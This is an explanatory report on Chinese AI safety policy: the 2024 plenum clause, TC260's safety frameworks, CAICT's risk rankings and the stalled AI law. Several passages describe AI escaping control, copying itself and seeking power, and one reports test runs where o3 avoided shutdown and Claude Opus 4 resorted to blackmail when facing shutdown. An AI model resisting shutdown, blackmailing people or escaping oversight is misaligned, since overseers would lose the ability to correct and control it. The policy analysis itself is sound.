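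### How the internet regulator interpreted it

Zhuang Rongwen, director of the CAC, gave Xinhua an interview on 12 August about what the plenum meant for cyberspace. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he listed three tasks for AI: developing China's own large models and computing power, guiding the use of AI across the economy, and maintaining safety "bottom lines". For the third task, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent AI from being misused to leak personal information, generate false information or violate intellectual property.

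Xinhua's English report of the interview, *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), opened with growth figures of more than 190 generative models registered for public use and over 600 million registered users.

Zhuang was speaking for a single regulator, and as the head of an internet agency he would naturally see AI as an internet problem. A commentary in the *People's Daily* that summer came much closer to the scientists' concerns. Sheehan reports that it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for technology to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Officials could therefore find support for either interpretation of what the Central Committee meant.

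### Competing readings of the clause

Sheehan, quoted by Bit Wise, first called the plenum's decision the "clearest indication" so far that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. The Economist called it Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he takes the "doomers" seriously, and said new restrictions on AI research might follow. Ng described it as one of the strongest public signals of concern among top leaders.

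On 17 July, while the plenum was in session, Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. It cited the *Science* paper that Yao and Xue had co-written. The article shows that the state press was willing to discuss these risks, but it is little evidence of what the resolution's drafters thought, since they must have finished most of their work by then.

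The best evidence for this reading is that the clause appears next to biosecurity and disaster relief. By late August Sheehan had concluded, more cautiously, that the Party seemed to mean large-scale threats to public safety, but that it was still unclear which ones. Even "large-scale" may be too strong, since Article 51, which contains the clause, also covers workplace accidents and unsafe food, which usually harm far fewer people than a pandemic. The article's measures are emergency command, relief and investigations to decide who was liable, all of which are possible only if society survives. The clause could easily cover a catastrophe, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests that it refers to extinction.

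Others might see it as an extension of the state's control over content and data. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government, a process Concordia AI compares to licensing. Regulators get access to a model before its release, and developers test it against a bank of questions, largely about politically unacceptable content, discrimination and commercial violations. Zhuang's interview fits this reading, as does the AI clause's placement in the same sentence as cybersecurity. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns more generally that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one.

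Sheehan rejects the reading that the clause is about content, because the Committee deals with generative AI in a separate passage on cyberspace and public opinion. The verbs also support him. The Committee wanted to *improve* the management of generative AI, which the CAC had been regulating for a year, but to *institute* oversight of AI safety, as if none existed. Content was therefore probably not the main concern. The clause could still cover data leaks or AI-assisted fraud, which are ordinary cybersecurity matters, and the CAC could still carry it out with the tools it already had.

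The clause is also only half a sentence, one of more than 300 items in a resolution that is not mainly about AI, so it does not show that the leadership was very anxious about AI. But oversight of AI safety is the only thing in Article 51 that the Committee wanted to create rather than improve, refine or strengthen, so somebody must have proposed it and the leadership agreed.

The clause was flexible enough for economists to welcome it too. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), of the Institute of Industrial Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, call the new system both an inevitable response to AI's risks and a first step that would remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth. They want the state to lead regulation, with help from markets and communities, so that AI serves the development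 of society.

### Emergency plans and new institutions

Concordia AI reports that high-level government plans on public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety in early 2025. This was the first follow-up to the Central Committee's clause, and it came in the same field where the Committee had placed the clause, which makes it more likely that the placement was deliberate. It also suggests an approach centred on responding to accidents, because emergency planners mostly prepare for when prevention fails and do not usually decide which technologies a company may build.

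At a Politburo study session in April, Xi called for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* and ChinaTalk both describe this as much more specific than the plenum's wording. But Article 51 had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety, so Xi was applying to AI roughly what the Party wanted for dangerous pathogens.

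The national standards committee TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. In January 2025, it issued a draft list of future standards, some of which would address loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

Sheehan had suggested watching whether China would create or strengthen institutions that focus on frontier safety. The evidence that it has done so is thin. Shanghai's government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory on 8 July 2024, a week before the plenum, so the plenum's AI safety clause cannot have caused it. By early 2025, Concordia AI had found no further news of the laboratory's activities. Beijing's institute, led by Zeng Yi with Wei Kai as his deputy, followed on 3 September. CnAISDA came next, but it had no evident power over companies.

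The CAC kept a large part of the work. In December 2025 Zhuang said that the CAC would tighten oversight of AI safety under the coming Five-Year Plan, according to MLex's *China plans tighter cyber, AI oversight under new five-year strategy, official says* (2025). He announced this alongside better protection for critical information infrastructure and data, still treating AI safety as a branch of cybersecurity sixteen months after his first interview.

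The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research academy, where Wei works, gave a less confident assessment in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance. It wrote that defences against AI risks were still at an exploratory stage, that testing was becoming harder, and that traditional management methods did not fit the technology well. The academy wanted to give industry a systematic framework for action, which suggests that the plenum's oversight system was not yet in full operation.

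### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

China's Five-Year Plans influence budgets and officials' priorities throughout the state. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan for 2026 to 2030. The previous plan referred only briefly to innovation in AI safety technology, while the new one includes safety measures in several sections, such as stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. The planners also want to manage risks over the whole life of an AI system, through "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Xi had said something very similar in April 2025.

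The planners' only concrete examples of AI's dangers were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which are much closer to Zhuang's list than to the scientists' warnings. They gave more attention to employment, and called for monitoring AI's effect on jobs and retraining workers. Concordia AI thinks it sensible to leave specific risks out of a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but none of the three examples the planners did include would threaten human survival.

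They also called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Concordia AI notes that the Chinese term can mean "general artificial intelligence" as well as AGI, and that "exploring" implies no timetable. Still, the plan encourages research towards the kind of system Gao Wen and his co-authors warned about in 2021, and sets no threshold at which that research should stop.

The annual reports that came out alongside the plan put slightly more emphasis on safety than before:

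- The government's work report called for "improving AI governance", the first time such language had appeared in one.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, wanted to speed up the construction of "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework".
- Industry minister Li Lecheng singled out safety for special emphasis and said that AI must "remain under the control of people".

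The commission's wording is the closest of the three to the plenum's clause. It also implies that the government was still building the system 20 months after the plenum.

At the meetings, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism for AI that would involve many departments and regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned there that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Both were delegates to the state's advisory body, so these were suggestions to the government, not policy.

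### The unfinished law

A national AI law could give the plenum's clause a firm legal basis. The CAC can issue rules within its own field, but a law could assign powers to several departments and set penalties that apply across the economy. In June 2023 the government announced that it planned to draft an AI law, and in May 2024 the State Council listed it as "under preparation" for submission to the legislature.

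Legal scholars had already written their own drafts of an AI law. Ng describes two, one from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one from a team led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both contain special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. Size is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can check it before anything goes wrong. The exemptions could leave a large gap, since many leading Chinese models are open.

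By 2024 most legal scholars who wrote on the subject wanted an AI law, according to the editors' introduction to a discussion by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues (2024) in a Beihang University journal. The scholars still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. The opening contribution argued that the law's core aim should be to give safety and development equal weight, so support for a law does not necessarily mean support for stricter limits.

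The legislature moved more slowly. In July 2024, the month of the plenum, one of its officials suggested relying on existing regulations and minor legislation for the time being. Lawmakers did this in 2025 by adding language on AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law. At a conference in Wuzhen that November, senior officials called for precise legal "red lines and high lines" for AI (China Daily, 2025). Li Mingzheng, a vice minister of justice, said there that development and security must advance together.

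In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to "accelerate research and legislation" on AI. In its own report, the legislature promised only to strengthen "legislative research". The wording was almost the same as a year earlier, except that AI now had a separate sentence. Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent and expected more piecemeal additions to existing laws. In July Xi was still calling for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI.

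Two years after the plenum, China had parts of an oversight system. Public chatbots had to pass a government review before release, emergency planners had listed AI as a risk, and the standards committee had begun to work on loss of control. China had no comprehensive AI law, and the main compulsory tests had grown out of worries about content. But the CAC could change those tests without waiting for the legislature. Ng pointed out in 2024 that when developers register a model, the CAC could ask them to assess whether it would help someone make biological weapons. The same procedure could cover a model's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown.

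## What do Chinese regulators' safety frameworks say about losing control of AI?

TC260, the standards committee that took up loss of control after the plenum, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first version it warned that AI might one day compete with humans for control, and in the third it wrote that AI was already showing signs of improving itself. Each framework is mostly about more ordinary problems, such as leaked data, false information and cyberattacks, and none of the three is legally binding.

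### Who writes the frameworks, and what force they have

TC260 works under the guidance of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe Framework 2.0 as the joint work of many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing. The national computer emergency response centre, also under the CAC, organised the drafting. The acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the firms that would apply the advice helped to write it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre for 3.0.

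The frameworks are not laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first framework a "toolbox", and China Media Project calls it a roadmap "or even a wishlist". Wen Yuheng, who researches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products (interview published in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

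Parts of a framework can later become binding. Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 with the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted its list of future standards four months after the first framework, and by October 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. Ten days after publishing 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. TC260 can work quickly, but labelling concerns content, which the CAC was regulating anyway, so these examples are weak evidence of how fast a standard on loss of control would follow.

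Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has grown cautious about new binding rules since it regulated generative AI, and keeps its influence through the yearly frameworks instead. China Media Project describes a strategy of "small incisions", in which the authorities prefer standards and guidelines to a single AI law. If they are right, the lack of a binding rule on loss of control isn't good evidence that the CAC dismisses the danger, because it has also held back from new binding rules on other dangers.

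Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks' main audience is domestic, since the first led to Chinese standards and the CAC released the second at its annual Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The CAC released 3.0 at the same annual event, on 14 September 2026. The language about control might still be meant mainly for foreigners, because TC260 publishes its frameworks in Chinese and English and presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. When 3.0 came out, Beijing was quarrelling publicly with American AI companies over extinction warnings, but TC260 can hardly have written a 130-page bilingual document as a reply to them.

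### The last of 26 risks

The TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks, some inherent in the technology and others from its application. The last, grouped under "ethical risks", is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The framework describes an AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

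The framework's official English translation states that "there is a risk" of AI trying to "seize" control. The Chinese is more guarded. China Media Project translates it as saying "it is not ruled out" that AI will compete with humans for control, which means only that the probability is above zero. Still, this was the first time a Chinese framework had set out such a scenario, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

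Scientists can test for some of these steps, such as self-copying, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. A program also doesn't need self-awareness to copy files or rent a server. Including it makes the scenario seem more remote than the other steps would suggest.

TC260 describes a struggle for control but does not say who would win, or whether humans could recover if they lost. The passage comes close to framing the risk as extinction, but presents it as a loss of control.

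The other 25 risks are more familiar. Some could go under more than one heading, but they divide roughly as follows.

| Subject | Risks in 1.0 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and technical security | 6 | Backdoors, stolen models, automated hacking |
| Data | 5 | Illegal collection, leaks, poor labelling |
| Content and public opinion | 4 | False information, "cognitive warfare" |
| Reliability and bias of models | 4 | Invented facts, reasoning nobody can trace |
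| Crime, weapons and physical safety | 3 | Help with making biological weapons |
| Discrimination and social order | 2 | Changing views of employment, fertility and education |
| Supply chain | 1 | Foreign restrictions on chips and software |
| AI escaping human control | 1 | Self-copying, seeking power |

The entry on supply chains, which covers being cut off from foreign chips, repeats Beijing's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures". This risk and the risk of AI taking control from humanity each have one entry under *anquan*.

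The countermeasures are better evidence of how far the drafters had thought through loss of control than the number of entries, since one risk can matter more than the other 25 together. For the ethical risks, TC260 proposes filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and setting up emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. These measures would do little about an AI that had already copied itself onto computers belonging to someone else.

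TC260's general measures include a more relevant proposal, that the authorities should register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach "a certain threshold" and require protection from design through maintenance. The scientists at Ditchley had asked for something similar in 2023. TC260 did not give a number for the threshold, so a developer could not tell from this passage whether its model was above it.

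### Leaps and circuit breakers

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It kept the previous year's scenario, but the scenario now begins with sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence that exceed expectations (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). A leap would make the danger harder to manage because officials would learn less about next year's model from testing this year's and would have less time to react.

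The committee also added a fifth principle to the original four, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. According to Sheehan and Singer, it calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when something passes a set limit, while one-click control lets a person cut it off with a single command. Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked for a "stop button" at the Security Council in 2023, two years before the committee recommended these controls to engineers.

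A stop button would not be enough in TC260's own scenario, where the AI has already copied itself. Users of an open model could also remove the button. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but they find its remedy unsatisfying because TC260 asks only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. A year later, in version 3.0, the committee acknowledged that users can strip an open model of its safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair all the copies at once.

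Another entry in 2.0 has "loss of control" in its title but is about people misusing AI. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because terrorists could use AI to learn how to make them. TC260 recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data, as it did in 1.0.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of *shikong* for AI and generally treats it as the opposite of control. It can mean that a machine stops working as people intend, or that people lose the ability to manage it. TC260 uses the word in version 1.0 of its framework for malfunctions in finance and transport, and in version 3.0 for a single malfunctioning robot among many. Counting uses of the word would therefore overstate concern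 about superintelligence.

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. TC260 added a third category for "derivative" risks, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Jiang quotes passages on falling demand for labour, on the electricity, land and water that computing centres consume, and on people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The category also includes AI that escapes human control. That is a strange place for it, since an AI would seek power because of how the system itself works, and TC260 defines risks of that kind as inherent. The drafters seem to have thought of loss of control as an extreme form of social disruption more than as an engineering fault.

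### The interpretations on the regulator's website

Chinese regulators often publish articles by experts to explain a new document. One such article about 2.0 is on the CAC's website. The Straits Times reports that it presents the new principle as a guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten "human survival and development", and mentions a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose".

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave the same explanation in very similar words. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, Hong writes that 2.0 has brought "the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy. His examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's site that the framework should protect national security, social stability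 and the long-term survival of humanity.

These scholars' readings, which describe the purpose of the fifth principle as human survival, don't bind the CAC. But they carry more weight than a lecture or a newspaper interview because the CAC published them on its website as a guide to its own document.

Wang goes further than the document supports. He calls version 2.0 a "major leap" because, he says, its core aim has moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. That fairly describes the new principle and the appendix, but most of the nearly thirty risks have little to do with AI escaping human control. Wang's laboratory tests models for dangerous abilities, so he has reason to welcome a framework that makes such work central. Hong's use of "existential" is also broad, since an attack with a weapon of mass destruction could be catastrophic without causing human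 extinction.

### Self-improvement in the present tense

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with the year's progress in AI agents and the growing power of automated cyberattacks. It then says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

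In 2024 TC260 could not rule out a future danger. In 2026 it treated the process that might lead to that danger as visible, and only the outcome as uncertain. In the preface, TC260 explains the danger through AI self-improvement, without mentioning self-awareness. Gao Wen's group described self-improvement as a possibility in 2021, and the Beijing dialogue wanted to forbid it unless humans approved and assisted. TC260 does not say in the preface whether humans approve each step of the self-improvement it describes, and it calls for vigilance, which is a much weaker demand than a red line.

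The statement of principles has also changed since version 1.0, and TC260 now wants experts to study agreed guidelines for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). Beijing had accepted the word "catastrophic" in a joint text at Bletchley. Here a body under the CAC's guidance uses it in its own document, though only to call for research.

The list of harms that call for timely action has grown too. In 1.0 it covered threats to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. Version 3.0 reverses the order and adds "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) at the end. The word *shengcun* (生存) can mean subsistence as well as survival, and Chinese officials often use it to mean subsistence when they discuss human rights. "Survival" is the more natural translation here because the phrase follows national security and refers to humanity as a whole. The committee does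 not mention extinction in the preface or the principles, and gives no probability.

The first danger TC260 names under the fifth principle is that AI agents may behave uncontrollably. TC260 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same four measures Xi listed in July.

On the same page that refers to catastrophe, TC260 calls promoting innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务). It had already done so in 1.0, so this was not a response to the warnings of 2026. In both versions the next clause makes preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal", so a ministry that wants faster growth and one that wants more caution can each quote half of the sentence. TC260 kept this order even after it concluded that AI was accelerating itself. However, a standards committee could hardly have demoted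 innovation on its own when the Party leadership insists on pursuing development and security together.

Wen's reading is more favourable. He told state television that regulators should match safety measures to the risks they find along the way, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This works well if the risks appear early and in small ways, but less well for the sudden leap that TC260 described in version 2.0.

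The first principle raises a similar difficulty. TC260 recommends regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which developers can make mistakes and correct them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a medical chatbot gives bad advice, but a developer can't easily undo an AI's escape onto other people's servers. TC260 says sandboxes are for cases where the risk is controllable, which someone has to judge before the trial begins.

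### How much of 3.0 is about control

Version 3.0 still classifies escape from human control as a derivative risk. The English half of the document has about 19 pages classifying risks, with about ten on risks in the application of AI and about three on derivative risks. TC260 says derivative risks also include AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, so escape must take up only part of those three pages.

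TC260 now also discusses loss of control among the inherent risks. It describes models that misbehave in ways their developers did not intend, and notes that this makes AI harder to control, interrupt and test. This is one of 17 entries, seven of which concern data, from unclear sources to faulty synthetic data. The rest cover problems such as bias, invented facts and insecure chips.

TC260 similarly devotes about 14 English pages of the appendices to managing the risks of AI agents, and three to the principles of trustworthy AI, which put human control first in version 2.0. Agents are relevant to loss of control because an AI that can use tools, hold passwords and carry out long tasks has more ways to escape supervision than one that only answers questions. But many of the risks TC260 lists for agents are ordinary security failures, such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions and corrupted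 memory.

State television presented 3.0 almost entirely as a matter of good management. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reproduces the report, which covers testing, companies' duties and the equal importance of development and security. The report does not use the term *shikong*. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said two problems need attention: incomplete testing for polluted training data, backdoors and weak guardrails, and poor coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. His centre helped to draft 3.0, so he presumably knew about the sentence on self-improvement but considered it less urgent, or thought television viewers would.

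### What developers are asked to do

TC260's practical requests have become more detailed each year. In version 1.0, it asked developers to make AI easier to explain, disclose their systems' capabilities and risks, and remove features that people might abuse. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures arranged by stage, according to Geopolitechs. Developers should be able to roll back to an earlier version of a model, check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment, and keep logs afterward. The rollback and the circuit breaker are the measures most relevant to losing control, and both are used after something has gone wrong.

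According to CNR, version 3.0 of the framework says companies should build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of testing, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests should change as the technology does. If regulators required this testing for dangerous abilities such as self-copying, it would resemble what the scientists in the international dialogues have asked for. The testing is currently a recommendation. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

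The agent guidelines that the CAC and other authorities jointly issued in May 2026 are more specific. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over decisions that an agent makes on its own.

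This turns the principle of human control from 2.0 into something engineers can build into a product. It addresses failures such as an agent deleting the wrong files or spending money without permission. The final say is also less useful if a user approves hundreds of actions a day without reading them, or if the agent acts faster than anyone can object. But tools for detecting and blocking a misbehaving agent would also help against a more dangerous one, so the guidelines could reduce the larger risk even if their drafters considered only the smaller one.

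The idea has also begun to enter practice in testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, includes frontier tests in its 2026 safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. A benchmark can show which models have a dangerous ability, but it restrains a developer only if a regulator or customer acts on the score. In its January 2026 report, CAICT wrote that industry could develop sustainably only with a "safety core" (安全内核) inside the "development flywheel" (发展飞轮), the cycle in which innovation leads to new uses and new uses lead to more innovation. This view gives companies a reason to test their models but not much reason to stop building them.

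Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in testing for frontier risks, and that controlling politically sensitive content was still the main motive for its binding AI rules. They did not expect the emphasis on content to change. The agent guidelines are the clearest sign since then that regulators will make demands about what AI systems do as well as the content they produce.

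## How do Chinese risk assessments treat a catastrophe judged unlikely?

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a method for deciding which of nearly thirty AI risks a regulator should deal with first. CAICT accepted that AGI might escape human control and do very severe harm, but gave this danger medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely to happen soon. The ranking does not bind the ministry, but it matters because CAICT helps to write national standards.

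### CAICT's ranking

CAICT ranks a risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the results.

| Priority | What puts a risk there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Chatbots leaking data in certain industries |
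| Medium-low | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology | AGI becoming self-aware or escaping control |
| Low | An early stage of development, or a limited reach | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT gives loss of control medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots, but still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

Technological maturity may decide that order. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" counts as 1, "high" as 3 and "very high" as 4. On severity and likelihood alone, loss of control scores 4 + 1 = 5 and the data leak 1 + 3 = 4, so loss of control comes first. Adding their maturity scores, 1 and 3, brings loss of control to 6 and the leak to 7, which reverses the order. Multiplying the scores also reverses it, since loss of control leads 4 to 3 without maturity and trails 4 to 9 with it. Concordia AI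 reports no weights, and CAICT may combine the variables differently. But AGI is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so CAICT seems to mark loss of control down twice for the same reason.

There is still a reasonable case for counting maturity. Engineers who do not know how an AGI will work may waste money on safeguards for the wrong design, whereas they already know how to stop a chatbot leaking data. A planner could therefore fix the leak now and monitor the larger danger until useful action is possible. This works only if the warning comes early enough, and some precautions, such as a law or an agreement with Washington, take years.

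CAICT also makes loss of control look more remote by grouping it with self-awareness. Its evidence for self-awareness includes AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because programs can exchange signals that no human understands without being aware of anything. Milder failures of control have already happened in tests, and CAICT itself described some of them in its January 2026 report. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario where it was about to be shut down. Researchers built these scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the percentages are not forecasts, but the behaviour did occur in models that were not AGI.

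### Where the academy has numbers

CAICT has figures for the dangers it can test. The November report, which the translation newsletter ChinAI (2026) calls the *AI Safety/Security Research Report*, includes results for 15 Chinese coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously only 53.7% of the time.

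Concordia AI's summary gives the probability of loss of control only as "low". A tester can ask a coding model for malware a thousand times and count the successes, but cannot test an AGI that does not exist. In January, two months after ranking risks partly by probability, CAICT wrote that the probability of events such as AI replacing jobs or helping to make biochemical weapons is "hard to calculate" (难以计算). It did not mention loss of control there, but the probability of that would be even harder to calculate.

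In January CAICT wrote that "we must admit" the limits of current understanding, because its analysis is based on today's technology and on risks that have already appeared. That is a good reason to distrust a low rating for a danger that has not appeared yet. CAICT calls for a "dynamic" view of safety, which means revising the assessment as AI changes.

The November rating is a year old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. By September 2026, TC260 was writing that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. If CAICT applied its method again today, it could hardly give the same low scores for likelihood and maturity without explaining why.

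Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues, writing in a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal, also turn judgements into grades, sorting the risks of language models into high, medium and low. They analyse real incidents with the help of AI and human experts, then score the risks with a modified version of DREAD, a method from software security. The original DREAD rates how much damage an attack would do, how many users it would affect, and how easily attackers could find the weakness, exploit it and repeat the attack. This approach suits password theft much better than a catastrophe that has never happened, which leaves no incidents to analyse and may involve no attacker.

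### Three ways to rank a rare disaster

How much a low probability should count depends on the rule a planner uses. As an illustration, not taken from any Chinese document, suppose AI has either a 5% or a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people in the world within three years. Suppose also that an industrial accident that would kill 1,000 people has a 50% chance of happening in the same period.

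Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected loss:

- 5% × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths
- 0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths
- 50% × 1,000 = 500 expected deaths

| Rule | Extinction at 5% | Extinction at 0.1% | Industrial accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by expected loss | First | Second | Third |
| Rank by near-term likelihood | Second | Third | First |
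| Rank by severity | Joint first | Joint first | Third |

Under the expected-loss rule, AI should be a far greater concern than the accident, whether one accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction or the AI researchers'. The two risks would be equal only if that chance were about 1 in 16 million. The choice of estimate still affects how much a government should be willing to spend.

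Many planners would distrust this rule for the same reason. It lets a number that nobody can check outweigh every risk that someone has measured, and anyone could invent another such number. It is better to compare how much a given precaution would reduce each risk. If a safety programme removed one hundredth of a 0.1% chance of extinction, it would still save 80,000 lives in expectation, but someone would have to show that it had that effect. The arithmetic also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

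Under the likelihood rule, the period an estimate covers matters a great deal. The surveys' 5% had no deadline. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.15% for any three years. With Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years, extinction would rank first under all three rules. How worried someone is under the likelihood rule therefore depends mainly on when they expect AGI, and Chinese scientists such as Gao Wen and Andrew Yao disagree about that.

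Under the severity rule, a disaster's probability does not matter as long as the disaster is possible. This keeps planners from relying on falsely precise probabilities, but it gives them no way to choose between two disasters that could each kill everyone.

CAICT's ranking is closest to the likelihood rule, though severity presumably explains why loss of control is above the lowest tier. Under an expected-loss rule, a risk whose "very high" severity included human extinction would outweigh a data leak at almost any probability. CAICT's categories can show that one outcome is worse than another, but not that it is millions of times worse.

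In January CAICT also advised companies to set their own criteria for how much frontier risk to accept. This is sensible for errors in a customer-service chatbot, but a company is a poor judge of an acceptable chance of extinction because it would profit from the risk while everyone else bore nearly all of the loss.

### How Framework 3.0 grades risk

TC260 introduced its principles for grading AI risks in version 2.0 of its framework, as SESEC noted, and devoted an appendix to them in version 3.0. In the main text, TC260 recommends grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application "and other" (等) dimensions, then choosing measures to match the grade.

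The three criteria TC260 names there include neither likelihood nor severity, though "and other" leaves room for likelihood. They reflect severity indirectly, however. A fault can do more damage in a system that runs a power grid than in a photo editor, and it can reach more people in a product with 100 million users. A more intelligent system could do greater harm and could also be more likely to behave unexpectedly, so the intelligence criterion partly reflects both severity and likelihood. Overall, the approach resembles the severity rule more than the other two rules.

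TC260's questions have the advantage that developers can answer them with information they already have. Developers know where they plan to use a model and roughly how many people will use it, and they can test what it can do. They do not need to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, which CAICT says are hard to calculate.

However, scale is a misleading guide to the most dangerous case, a powerful model that its developer has not released. Such a model has no public users and no ordinary application, so it would rate low on two of the three criteria. Yet TC260 reports in the same framework that models have broken out of isolated test environments and intruded into real outside systems. The method could underrate a laboratory model that is about to escape, unless a very high level of intelligence can raise the grade by itself.

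TC260 applies the severity rule more directly in its September 2025 guide to AI emergencies, where likelihood is irrelevant because the incident has already happened. According to issue 23 of AI Safety in China, the guide sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data.

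The guide covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. It could still help in the early stages of such an event, since it tells companies to prepare response teams, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators.

### Bottom-line thinking, black swans and gray rhinos

Party leaders discuss rare disasters in terms of *bottom-line thinking* (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst while working for the best result. A bottom line can also be a limit that nobody may cross, as when TC260 calls for people to "strictly hold the safety bottom line". The phrase "worst-case and extreme scenarios", from the National Security Commission's meeting in May 2023, is literally "bottom-line thinking and extreme thinking" in Chinese.

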